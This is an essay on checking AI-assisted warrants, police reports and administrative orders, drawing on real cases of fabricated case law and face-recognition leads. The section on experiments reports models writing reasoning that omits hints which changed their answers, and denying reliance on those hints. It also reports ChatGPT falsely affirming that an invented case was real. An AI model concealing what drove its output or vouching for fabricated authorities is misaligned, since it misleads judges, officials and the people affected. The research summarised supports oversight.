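Since 2001, the FBI has required a form of source tracing for applications to wiretap or search suspected foreign agents in the United States. These applications go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government. Targets rarely learn of the surveillance, so a mistake the judge misses may never come to light. The FBI adopted the requirement, known as the Woods procedures, after the government admitted errors in about 75 applications. Michael Woods, an FBI lawyer, drafted the procedures.

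The agent must keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in the application. For a statement about an informant's reliability, the file needs confirmation from the agent who handles that informant. The agent also checks whether the target faces a criminal investigation or has worked as an FBI informant. A supervisor then confirms that the file contains the required support. When the FBI asks to renew the surveillance, the agent must verify the old statements again as well as the new ones.

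In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In the first application, for example, the FBI told the court that a key informant's past reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". This overstated his record, and his handling agent had not approved the wording. The FBI also left out that Page had for years been an approved contact of another US agency, which was relevant to how the court should view some of his dealings with Russians.

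An FBI lawyer later altered an email about that relationship to describe Page as "not a source", and he pleaded guilty in 2020. A checker who traced a statement to the altered email would have found that the two matched. For a fact this important, the checker should get the document directly from whoever wrote it.

The Inspector General then examined 29 applications from eight FBI field offices to see whether the Page case was unusual. In March 2020, he reported that the FBI could not find the Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported facts, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. In his full audit, published in September 2021, he counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures across the 29. The FBI and the Justice Department acknowledged 209 errors in the applications and considered four of them material.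 Of more than 7,000 applications approved between January 2015 and March 2020, about 180 had a missing or incomplete Woods file.

Auditors did not choose the 29 applications at random, so their results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole FBI. Many of the errors were small. The Justice Department reviewed the same applications in 2020 and maintained that none of the errors had invalidated a surveillance order. Still, agents and supervisors had signed to confirm checks they had done badly or not at all. The FBI's own reviews were unlikely to catch this, because field offices learned in advance which applications reviewers would examine and could gather the missing documents.

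The Woods procedures let auditors count the errors because each statement had to have a supporting document on file, which ordinary warrant affidavits don't require. But the procedures mostly checked what the agent had written, so an agent could document every statement and still leave out a fact that would have changed the court's view. After the 2019 report, the FBI changed its forms to make agents confirm that they had passed on information that might undermine probable cause.

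### The search of Qeyeon Tolbert's apartment

On 14 February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another man twice from behind. The victim walked home, and paramedics found him dead in his bathtub the next day. *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an appeal court opinion, describes the police investigation. Six days after the shooting, detectives watching a live camera saw a man leave the area of 403 East 152nd Street, near the scene, and go to a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's. The detectives obtained the shop's video and sent still images to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which shares intelligence between police agencies.

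The center used Clearview AI, a search engine that compares a face with billions of images collected from the internet. The search returned eight photos, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), a case page by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio, which supports Tolbert in the case. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) notes that the center's email called him a "likely match".

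In his affidavit, Detective Michael Legg wrote that by "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect. He added that the man was on parole at apartment 1 of 403 East 152nd Street. He did not mention face recognition or the photos of other people. He also left out the search report's warning that the results were leads for investigators to verify independently and must not be used in any court filing. The judge signed the warrant the same day. Officers searched the apartment the next day and found a 9 mm handgun and a black Adidas jumpsuit.

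Legg's sentence about the identification combined the claim that the customer in the shop was Tolbert with the claim that the customer was the gunman. Clearview had compared the customer with photos from the internet, so its results could suggest that he was Tolbert. Tolbert's parole address supported that claim quite well, since detectives had just seen the customer leave the area of the same building. But neither the search nor the address showed that the customer was the gunman. For that, the police had only their own comparison of the customer's build, clothes, hair and walk with those of the man on the street camera.

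Checking the other statements against their sources would have raised more questions. In one paragraph of the affidavit, the gunman runs north after the shots, and in the next he runs south. Legg wrote that the man later ran towards number 403, but Tolbert's lawyers argued that the cameras showed him entering and leaving number 363 that night. Legg could also have strengthened his application by mentioning that the front door of number 403 opens directly into apartment 1 and that detectives had watched the suspect use it. He recorded the layout in a report dated the day after he applied for the warrant, too late for the judge to consider it.

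In January 2025, after a hearing on whether the affidavit was misleading, the trial judge excluded all the evidence from the search. He compared the fusion center to an anonymous informant and said a warning of its unreliability would have raised "a red flag". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that prosecutors told the appeal court they probably could not convict Tolbert without the evidence. In February, an Ohio appeal court refused to order a judge to issue findings of fact in what appears to be the same case, according to Law360's *Court Won’t Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025).

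On the first appeal, in September 2025, the Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the ruling because the trial judge had never determined whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough for probable cause. It sent the case back without deciding whether Legg had misled the issuing judge.

The trial court has since ruled for Tolbert again, judging by the brief that the ACLU and other groups filed in April 2026 in the prosecutors' second appeal. This time it held in a written judgment that a warrant application is a court filing and so fell under Clearview's restriction. Prosecutors disagree and argue that the disputed identification had no bearing on probable cause to search the apartment. The appeal was still undecided in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026), which relays Cleveland.com's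 reporting.

The restriction seems a weak reason to exclude the evidence. When reviewing a warrant application, judges may consider hearsay and other material that they could not admit at trial, and a disclaimer on a search report should not change that. The better objection is that Legg presented a tentative lead as a settled fact. The ACLU compares this to *Pinkney v. Meadville*, in which an officer swore that a witness had "recognized" a suspect in a photo. The witness had said only that the man looked "an awful lot like" the one he saw throw a punch.

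In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), a suspect had said on a recording that he looked up his victim's address in court records. The detective inferred that he had done this online on his computer, but didn't tell the judge that this was an inference. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that the evidence from the computer had to be excluded. It held that an affiant must disclose an inference if it bears closely on probable cause and the reasoning behind it is complex enough that the judge should have a chance to test it.

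Legg could have written in his affidavit that a face search had returned several people, that one of them was on parole at the address police were already watching, and that detectives had compared that man's clothes and walk with the gunman's. A judge might well have approved the warrant on those facts too. By leaving out the face search, Legg put at risk a murder prosecution that depended on the evidence.

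### Confirming a face match

The detectives in Cleveland also compared the shop images with other pictures of Tolbert to verify the match. A Maryland detective relied on the same step in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who had never been to Maryland. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) gives the account of the ACLU, which represents her. Someone on a mailing list of police and private investigators had run a bank fraud suspect's photo through face recognition and sent back her name. The detective swore that he had confirmed the identification by comparing photos, and she spent six months in jail.

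A detective's visual comparison adds little because the software has already selected for resemblance, so an innocent person at the top of the list will often look like the suspect. Research cited in the ACLU's brief suggests that people err about half the time when deciding which faces on such a list match the search image.

Evidence other than the face gives better confirmation of a face match. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against a detective who allegedly had him arrested for cheque fraud on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by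 AI", but did not decide whether the detective was liable.

Robert Dillon is suing police in Florida after a face search listed him as a possible match for a man who approached a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* describes his complaint, which says the suspect was reportedly a regular customer there, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to the town. The complaint alleges that the officer left important exculpatory evidence out of his warrant application. No court has tested these claims yet, but an officer looking for omitted facts should ask early on where the person named by the software lives.

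The Minnesota burglary case *State v. Archambault* is an example of independent support for a face recognition match. An analyst ran a suspect's image through face recognition, looked through 20 booking photos and chose Gerald Archambault as a possible match. She didn't keep the results, so nobody could later check who else had been on the list. In 2024, the court excluded the face recognition evidence as unreliable, but it let the prosecution continue because someone had separately identified Archambault in a tip to the police.

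Police in northeast Ohio now need this kind of confirmation often. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* reports 975 searches for 158 police agencies in nearly six months under Cuyahoga County's contract with Clearview. Most of the searches concerned theft or fraud, where a detective may have less time to look for other evidence than in a homicide. One search by a suburban police department returned 284 leads.

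### When AI writes the account of events

A language model can write the whole account on which suspicion rests, whereas a face search gives the police a name. In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis described an extreme case in a footnote to a 223-page opinion on immigration agents' use of force around Chicago. She had watched body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to write a narrative for a report. She wrote that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", according to Lauer (2025) in the Associated Press article *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports,’*.

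Ellis had found discrepancies between official accounts and the footage, but she did not establish that ChatGPT had caused them. Still, if a reviewer traced each statement in such a report to its source, the agent's sentence and the images could support only a few. The rest would be the model's guesses at what usually happens. The criminologist Ian Adams told Lauer that courts judge force largely from the perspective of the particular officer at that moment. A language model has no access to what the agent saw or feared unless the agent describes it.

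Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, calls the broader problem "generative suspicion". Resch's *Generative Suspicion* summarises Ferguson's argument for defence lawyers. A police report is often the only official record of an incident. Judges use it to decide on probable cause and detention, and lawyers use it to negotiate pleas. Ferguson argues that if a language model writes the report, words the model predicts can replace evidence an officer gathered, and the mistake can persist through the rest of the case.

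Ferguson's main example is Draft One, a tool from the body-camera company Axon. It transcribes the camera's audio. The officer then selects the type of crime from 12 categories, its severity, and whether there was an arrest. The tool uses these to write a narrative with bracketed gaps for details such as names and legal justifications. So the officer classifies the event before the narrative is written. A checker should watch for language that fits the chosen crime better than it fits the recording.

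Errors can enter at several points. Transcription is less accurate for some dialects and accents, and the software may replace a speaker's words with supposedly more objective ones. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, reported that a police narrative written with the AI tool Draft One had placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. They stopped accepting AI-written narratives from police because an officer who testified to such an error could seriously damage a case.

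A good reply to Ferguson is that recordings make these reports easier to check than ordinary ones. An officer who writes from memory at the end of a shift may also misremember who was there or what a witness said, and there is often nothing to compare the report against. A draft made from body-camera audio can be compared with the recording. If software linked each sentence to the relevant moment, a supervisor could play the few seconds behind an important claim. Checking the footage might well have exposed the King County error.

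The reply is convincing for spoken words but weaker for what an officer saw, partly because Axon encourages officers to narrate events aloud so that the transcript is more complete. If an officer says "he's reaching for his waistband", the audio proves only that the officer said it. The recording is also useful only if someone plays it. Researchers have tested how carefully officers and supervisors review AI drafts.

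A checker cannot tell from a recording alone which words came from the officer and which from the software. That takes an audit trail, the stored record of inputs, prompts, model version, drafts and human edits. Resch cites research by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which found that Draft One did not keep its original drafts. In Lafayette, Indiana, the police could not identify which reports officers had written with it. The Policing Project at New York University has proposed a law that would require agencies to keep the first AI draft and its audit trail, and to tell prosecutors and the person under investigation that they had used AI.

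I would put the duty to trace sources on the affiant, before any application reaches a judge.

 The affiant has the case file, while the judge usually has only the affidavit and sometimes very little time.

### What a judge can ask

A judge can still test an affidavit by asking where its statements came from. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a US non-profit that supports state courts, has published a bench card for this purpose, a short guide for judges to use while they work. The card, *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, is for judges and magistrates who decide warrant applications, especially in emergencies or when only one side is present. It covers the reliability, sufficiency and source of the information, and lists facial recognition as a tool that needs closer scrutiny. The NCSC also recommends the card to police and prosecutors so they know what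 judges will expect.

The judge could have raised those three concerns about the Tolbert affidavit with fairly simple questions. To check the source, the judge could have asked who or what made the identification, and Legg would have had to mention the face search. To check reliability, the judge could have asked how certain the result was and whether anyone else had come up. To check sufficiency, the judge could have asked what connected apartment 1 to the shooting if the identification turned out to be wrong. Legg could then have explained that the front door opened directly into the apartment.

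These questions would take a few minutes, even over the telephone, but they help only if the affiant knows the answers. Legg had worked on the investigation and received the search results himself. An officer who signs an AI draft without checking where its statements came from may have nothing to tell the judge beyond what is in the draft.

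## Checking the legal authorities and the reasoning

An order based on accurate facts is justified only if the law supports it. A language model can invent a court decision, including party names and a citation number, or cite a real decision for a point its judges never considered. In 2025, two Indian tax officers and a US federal judge issued orders containing invented law, and nobody noticed until the orders had taken effect.

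### Three orders with invented law

India's tax department assesses many returns through its National Faceless Assessment Centre, whose officers do not normally meet the taxpayer. On 27 March 2025, an officer there assessed the income of the company KMG Wires at ₹27.91 crore (279.1 million rupees), about nine times what it had declared. Most of the difference was a single addition of ₹22.66 crore. To support it, the officer cited three court decisions that do not exist, according to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*. The officer had also shown no calculation and had not invited the company to respond, according to itatonline's *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC* (2025).

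The company's lawyers told the Bombay High Court that the cited decisions could not be found, and the department admitted this. PTI's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) reports that the court called them AI-generated. On 6 October 2025, just over six months after the assessment, the court quashed it along with the tax demand and a penalty notice.

The department had to start again and give the company seven days' notice of any decision it meant to cite. That condition is probably the most useful part of the ruling, because it gives the party with the strongest motive to find a fake case time to look for it before the department issues an order.

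In the second case, a firm called Faiz Enterprise lost its registration for India's goods and services tax on 15 December 2025. The state tax officer had relied on three decisions. One did not exist, according to *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments* (Kanoi, 2026). The other two were real rulings of the Madras and Calcutta high courts, but the citations were wrong and neither applied to the dispute.

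The firm asked the officer to restore its registration, and he refused. Its appeal within the department should have been a second check on the order, but it left the cancellation in place. Taxo's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026) reports that the firm then showed the Gujarat High Court that the citations were false. The officer, who was on probation, admitted that he had drafted the order with AI, and apologised. On 20 August 2026, eight months after the cancellation, the court set aside every order in the case and told the department to start again with a fresh notice, as LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports.

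The American case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, concerns a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025, District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations by four people who may not exist.

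Within two days, the state's lawyers asked for a correction. On 23 July, Wingate replaced the order with a version backdated to 20 July and removed the original from public view. The new version still cited a 1974 decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Vance and Bose (2025) searched for that case and reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that it either did not exist or had the wrong citation. On 1 August, Wingate refused to explain the errors beyond calling them clerical, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Later that month, he issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order, including the *Cousins* citation.

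Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes a passage in which the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeal court, said the fake case was discovered at oral argument. By then more than a year had passed since the reporters' article. On 22 October 2026, the court vacated the injunction after about 14 months and gave the case to a different judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. One of the three appeal judges joined only the opinion's final paragraph, which contains the result, so the harsh criticism of Wingate comes from the other two.

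In the two Indian tax cases, the losing side pointed out the false citations. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers knew who was suing them, so they immediately noticed the invented plaintiffs. The fake Fourth Circuit decision, *Cousins*, was harder to recognize. Reporters looked it up and questioned it in print, but it still went into the injunction the following month. Because a judge grants a warrant ex parte, no opposing party can check the citations before the search.

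### Whether one false citation should undo an order

The Supreme Court of India set the strictest rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), where a tribunal had relied on AI-generated precedents. The Court declared such a decision "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fake material influenced the outcome.

The Supreme Court applied the rule in September 2026 when it set aside a customs penalty of about ₹425 crore for passing off natural diamonds as lab-grown ones. SCC Online's *Supreme Court sets aside ₹425.27-crore Customs penalty order* (2026) reports that the judges looked up the cited authorities one by one. Some did not exist, and some real cases did not support the points the customs officer cited them for. A High Court had rejected the importer's challenge that January.

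The rule did not clear the importer, since a different officer of the same rank must now decide the case again. The rule also spares the court from guessing what persuaded the first officer. It would do more harm in an urgent case. If one bad citation led a court to strike down a well-founded order closing an unsafe clinic, the clinic could stay open until someone issued a new order.

The Fifth Circuit had no such rule, so it had to consider the effect of the errors. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge asked at oral argument whether the panel could confidently find that the invented citations had not swayed Wingate. Wingate maintained that the errors did not affect his core reasoning. But according to the opinion quoted in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), he had merely removed the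 false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. A reader may reasonably wonder what a conclusion rested on if the judge can delete several supporting reasons without changing it.

### Four questions about each authority

Two days before the Faiz judgment, the Gujarat tax administration issued instructions on AI to its officers, and the court said it would treat any breach as contempt. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the instructions. Officers must verify every decision, statute, rule and circular in a primary official source before putting it in an order, and confirm that judgments are still good law. Where the AI tool has paraphrased a ruling, they must find and reproduce the original paragraph. They must also apply the law to the facts themselves.

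In practice, an officer has to answer four questions about each authority, and software is more helpful with some than with others.

| Question | What software can do | What needs legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Look up its name, court, date and citation number in an official database and flag any mismatch. | Very little, though the officer should still open the document. |
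| Is it still good law? | List later decisions, amendments and repeals. | Whether a later ruling affected the relevant part, and which version of the law applied at the time. |
| Does its own text support the claim? | Find the passage and compare a quotation word for word. | Whether the passage decided the case or was only a remark in passing. |
| Does it fit these facts? | Point out similarities and differences between the two cases. | Which differences matter, and why. |

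Checkers have to compare every detail of a citation with the source, because a real citation number can be attached to a false description of the case. In an earlier Gujarat case, *Marhabba Overseas*, a tax authority cited a High Court ruling on the right to a fair hearing. TaxGuru reports an objection that the citation number belonged to a Supreme Court decision about the meaning of "manufacturing process".

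The lookup also has to use a source other than the model that wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and it answered yes. The court fined him, a colleague and their firm US$5,000.

The later questions are harder to automate. Linna and Linna (2025) explain why in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a conceptual paper that does not test any particular system. A statute may have changed since the events in the case, and transitional provisions may bring its parts into force on different dates. A special law may displace a general one, but only for people with a certain legal status, such as consumers. Terms like "reasonableness" have no fixed meaning. Linna and Linna conclude that techniques such as having the model retrieve documents before it answers can solve narrow problems, but not those that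 call for discretion.

The pharmacy burglary shows how an authority can pass the first questions and fail the last. Suppose Detective Reyes asks her drafting tool for legal support for searching Daniel Hart's apartment, and it cites *United States v. Garza* for the claim that offenders keep evidence at home. The case is real, and we can assume no later court has overruled it. But the court in *Garza* wrote about drug dealers, so "offenders" is too broad. The police in that case had also documented the suspect's part in a cocaine delivery, while nothing in Reyes's file suggests that Hart deals drugs. A program that screens only for invented cases would pass the citation.

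Reyes should also look for decisions that go against her. *United States v. Wilson*, in which the warrant failed because nothing linked the apartment to the crime, is closer to Hart's situation. The Gujarat instructions partly address this problem by requiring officers to give reasons when they reject a decision the taxpayer has cited. But Hart cannot cite anything because he does not know about the application, so *Wilson* will come up only if Reyes finds it or the judge already knows of it.

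Judge Wingate has changed his procedure. In his letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity for an early draft, which went onto the docket before the usual review. A second clerk now independently reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, so this step should prevent another citation like *Cousins*, but it will catch a misdescribed case only if the second clerk reads the printout. Wingate does not mention *Cousins* in the letter, although reporters had questioned the citation almost three months earlier.

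An authority should make these checks before it sends even a preliminary notice. The Delhi High Court made this point to India's tax departments in *J M Jain v. Union of India*, as recorded in itatonline's *MS J M JAIN PROP SH JEETMAL CHORARIA versus UNION OF INDIA*. People often pay or settle when they receive a notice, so no court sees the citations behind it.

### Good reasons and real causes

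Even when an order passes all four questions, a reader may still not know why the AI system recommended it. The stated reasons, whether given in the order or by the system, can be useful in two ways. They can offer an argument that the reader can test against the evidence and the law. They can also accurately describe what produced the result, which researchers call faithfulness.

The stated reasons for a recommendation can be accurate and legally sufficient even when something else influenced it. Suppose a system recommends cancelling a café's licence, citing three failed hygiene inspections. An official can confirm the inspections and read the rule that allows cancellation. But if the system would have recommended only a warning for a café with the same record in a richer part of town, the location influenced the result, and the stated reasons would not show it.

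People also give reasons that differ from their motives, sometimes without knowing it. A language model makes this problem worse because it can write a fluent justification for almost any outcome in seconds. An official who has to write the reasons herself may struggle to do so and realize that the decision is wrong, but she can miss that warning if a model writes them for her.

### Experiments on faithfulness

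Researchers have tested this mostly on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, gave two such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, very probably because of it, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

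When the models took an answer from a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, they gave an ordinary argument for the answer. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an official should not assume that an explanation is true because it is long and careful.

Planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and the same question with the rivers swapped. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. Some models did this systematically and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. These figures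 cover only unfaithfulness that shows up as a contradiction, which may be why the same Claude model scored so much better here than in the hint experiment.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 newer models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. An agency therefore cannot assume that a figure from one model applies to the system it has bought.

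Young also found, using a keyword count, that the models acknowledged the hint about 87% of the time in their working but about 29% of the time in the final answer. An official who receives only the finished recommendation is therefore reading the less informative part. An audit trail that keeps the working would give her more information, although some suppliers show users only a summary of the working.

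Asking the model what it relied on may not help either. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden told models that they might see unusual content in the question and asked them to report whether they had used it. The models still often denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that hint experiments make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can adopt a professor's answer without doing any work, so it has nothing to write down. When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them to use them, the models almost always wrote that work down. This is reassuring for a long tax calculation but less so for bias, because a reaction to a name or a neighbourhood takes no more work than copying a professor's answer.

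All these experiments used test questions or puzzles instead of warrant applications or licence files, so the percentages do not carry over to real orders. But the experiments do show that an official cannot establish what caused a recommendation by reading the reasons that came with it.

### Changing one fact and running the system again

A better way for the checker to look for a hidden cause is to copy the file, change one legally irrelevant fact, run the system again and compare the results.

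In an invented case, Amina Yusuf runs a café. A city licensing office uses an AI system that reads each file and recommends a warning, a suspension or a cancellation. The system recommends cancelling Yusuf's licence, citing three failed hygiene inspections in 18 months. Under the law, the office "may" cancel a licence after repeated serious failures.

The official makes a second copy of the file and changes the holder's name to Anna Young throughout, including in letters and inspectors' notes, because a leftover "Ms Yusuf" would spoil the comparison. She keeps the model version, prompt and settings the same. Language models can give different answers to identical files, so she runs the model 20 times on each file.

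| Version of the file | Runs recommending cancellation |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 20 |
| Holder's name changed | 9 of 20 |
| Original name, two of the three failures removed | 16 of 20 |

If the name made no difference, a gap as large as 17 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The recommendation therefore probably depends on the name, although the stated reasons are all about hygiene.

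The third row shows a separate test, in which the official reduced the number of failed inspections from three to one, a change that should matter. Without repeated failures, the law no longer allowed cancellation, but the system recommended it almost as often. The three failures appear in the stated reasons but seem to have had little effect on the outcome. An official who tested only irrelevant facts would have missed this.

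The failed test does not mean that Yusuf should keep her licence, because the café's three serious failures might justify closing it whoever owns it. But the official can no longer give the recommendation any weight and has to decide from the file. The office should also review earlier cancellations, because the same fault probably affected other people.

Even if all three versions had given the expected results, the official could not have ruled out bias or error. She tested only one substitute name, and the system could still react to the café's street, the language of its menu or the spelling in Yusuf's letters, any of which may hint at her background. Twenty runs would usually miss a small difference, such as 85% against 75%, which could still affect many people across thousands of licences. A system would also pass the name test if it recommended cancellation for everyone, or if it treated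 both women alike but misread the hygiene code.

Karvonen and Marks ran a test of this kind on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave language models CVs with names that suggested different races and sexes. In simple settings, an instruction not to discriminate removed the differences between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. The differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, so a checker should not assume in advance which group a bias will favour.

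Few officials could run 60 comparisons for each licence, and a magistrate on the telephone at night could not run any. An agency could more sensibly run the test on a sample of files before it starts using a system, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Deciding again without the AI's answer

The other practical test is to give the file to someone who has not seen the AI's recommendation. That person decides and writes down the reasons before comparing them with the AI's. Judge Dezem in São Paulo does something similar on his own by deciding a case before asking for a draft. A second person is more independent, and hiding the recommendation guards against automation bias.

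Suppose a second official reads Yusuf's original file. She notices that an inspector withdrew the third failure because he had used the wrong checklist. That leaves two failures, and she decides on a short suspension. The first official had only confirmed that three inspection reports existed, as the recommendation stated. The second had no claim to confirm, so she had to work out what the file contained.

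Rerunning the system can reveal what influences its output, including a bias that no reader could see. A blind decision shows whether a person can reach the same result from the evidence and the law, regardless of what the AI system did.

An official's disagreement with the AI does not prove that the AI was wrong, because two reasonable officials may also decide differently when the law gives them discretion. An agency can allow for this by first measuring how often its officials disagree with each other on the same files. If two officials disagree in 15% of cases, and an official and the AI disagree in 40%, the agency should examine the difference.

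Agreement between the second official and the system can also mislead, because the official may share the system's bias or the file may already contain the AI's errors. An official who received only the AI summary in the Hart case would read that the clerk saw Hart behind the pharmacy, and might well approve the search. A blind decision should therefore start from the recordings and original documents.

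The courts in these cases ordered a fresh decision, but Wingate's successor and the new customs officer can read the earlier orders and will know how their predecessors ruled. Wingate's second clerk starts from the first clerk's draft, so all three see an earlier answer before reaching their own.

### Why the law asks for reasons

The tests take time, but a legal argument about police searches suggests they matter even if a system is usually right. In *Plausible Cause* (2017), the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that probable cause has never been only about the odds of wrongdoing. He argues that police must also explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, and that a judge must be able to examine that explanation.

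For a long time, requiring officers to explain their suspicions also kept out weak cases, because an officer who could not explain a suspicion was probably guessing. Brennan-Marquez points out that powerful prediction tools could force a choice between explanation and accuracy, because their predictions could be accurate even if they came with no explanation.

Brennan-Marquez thinks a judge's task is wider than reducing errors. Suppose a program predicts which houses contain illegal guns and is right eight times in ten, which is better than many detectives would do. If the judge only had to reduce errors, she might as well approve every address on the list. But even when the program is right about a house, she needs an explanation to ask whether the suspicion punishes people for lawful conduct, such as attending a certain mosque or visiting a relative in prison, and whether it respects other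 legal values unrelated to the probability of finding a gun.

Drug-detection dogs are a serious objection because courts accept their alerts even though dogs cannot give reasons. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests. But the alert supplies a single fact, the smell of drugs, and a person can explain why that fact matters. The gun program replaces the whole chain of reasoning from evidence to suspicion. A chemical test or a number plate reader is more like the dog, and a record of few errors may be enough for those.

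Brennan-Marquez's argument explains why an order needs reasons. It does not settle whether those reasons must also describe what moved the machine.

### Whether a sound justification is enough

Some lawyers would say that it is enough to check the stated argument. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished between how a judge reaches a conclusion and how she justifies it. A judge may start from a hunch, as long as the argument she then gives holds up. On this view, it would be odd to demand more of software, whose inner workings can at least be studied by experiment.

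US search law largely follows the same approach. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the defendants argued that officers had used a minor traffic violation as a pretext to stop them. The Supreme Court held that the officers' motives did not matter because the police had probable cause for the stop. It added that claims of racial discrimination belong under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. If a detective can support each statement in her affidavit, a judge applying *Whren* would have little reason to ask why the software first suggested the suspect.

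Those who think hidden causes matter can cite a licensing case, *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required the city's permission to run a laundry in a wooden building, which was a sensible precaution against fire. The Supreme Court found that the city had refused about 200 Chinese applicants but allowed some 80 others, who were not Chinese, to operate under similar conditions. Fire risk could have justified any one of the refusals. The discrimination was visible only when the Court compared them with the permits the city had granted.

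An AI system could repeat this pattern while documenting each decision better. Every cancellation might rest on real failed inspections, while cafés with the same record and different owners received only warnings. Checking each cancellation against its evidence would not reveal the unfairness, which lies partly in how the other cafés were treated. Hiding the real reason also denies the recipient a fair chance to respond. Yusuf could spend weeks disputing the inspections when, with a different name, she would have received only a warning.

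When the law leaves no discretion, as with a fee set by a fixed table, a justification that can be checked is enough. When the law says "may", several outcomes can be lawful, so a sound justification shows only that the order was permissible. To explain why this person received the harsher outcome, the agency also needs results from reruns and blind decisions over many cases, which a court reviewing its orders could ask to see.

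Warrants are harder to classify. The judge decides whether the facts amount to probable cause, and under *Whren* a well-supported application is generally enough. But the police choose whom to investigate and which applications to make, and if software guides that choice, it can be biased before the judge sees anything. A judge who reads one sound affidavit at a time is unlikely to notice the bias, just as an official in San Francisco who looked at a single laundry was unlikely to notice discrimination across all of them.

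## How carefully human reviewers read

Any check on an order's facts, law or reasoning needs a person who reads closely. Courts seldom record whether judges do, but Utah's electronic warrant system logs, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these logs to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Police could not yet buy generative AI tools, so the study shows how judges read applications that officers had written themselves, often from templates.

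### What the Utah clock measured

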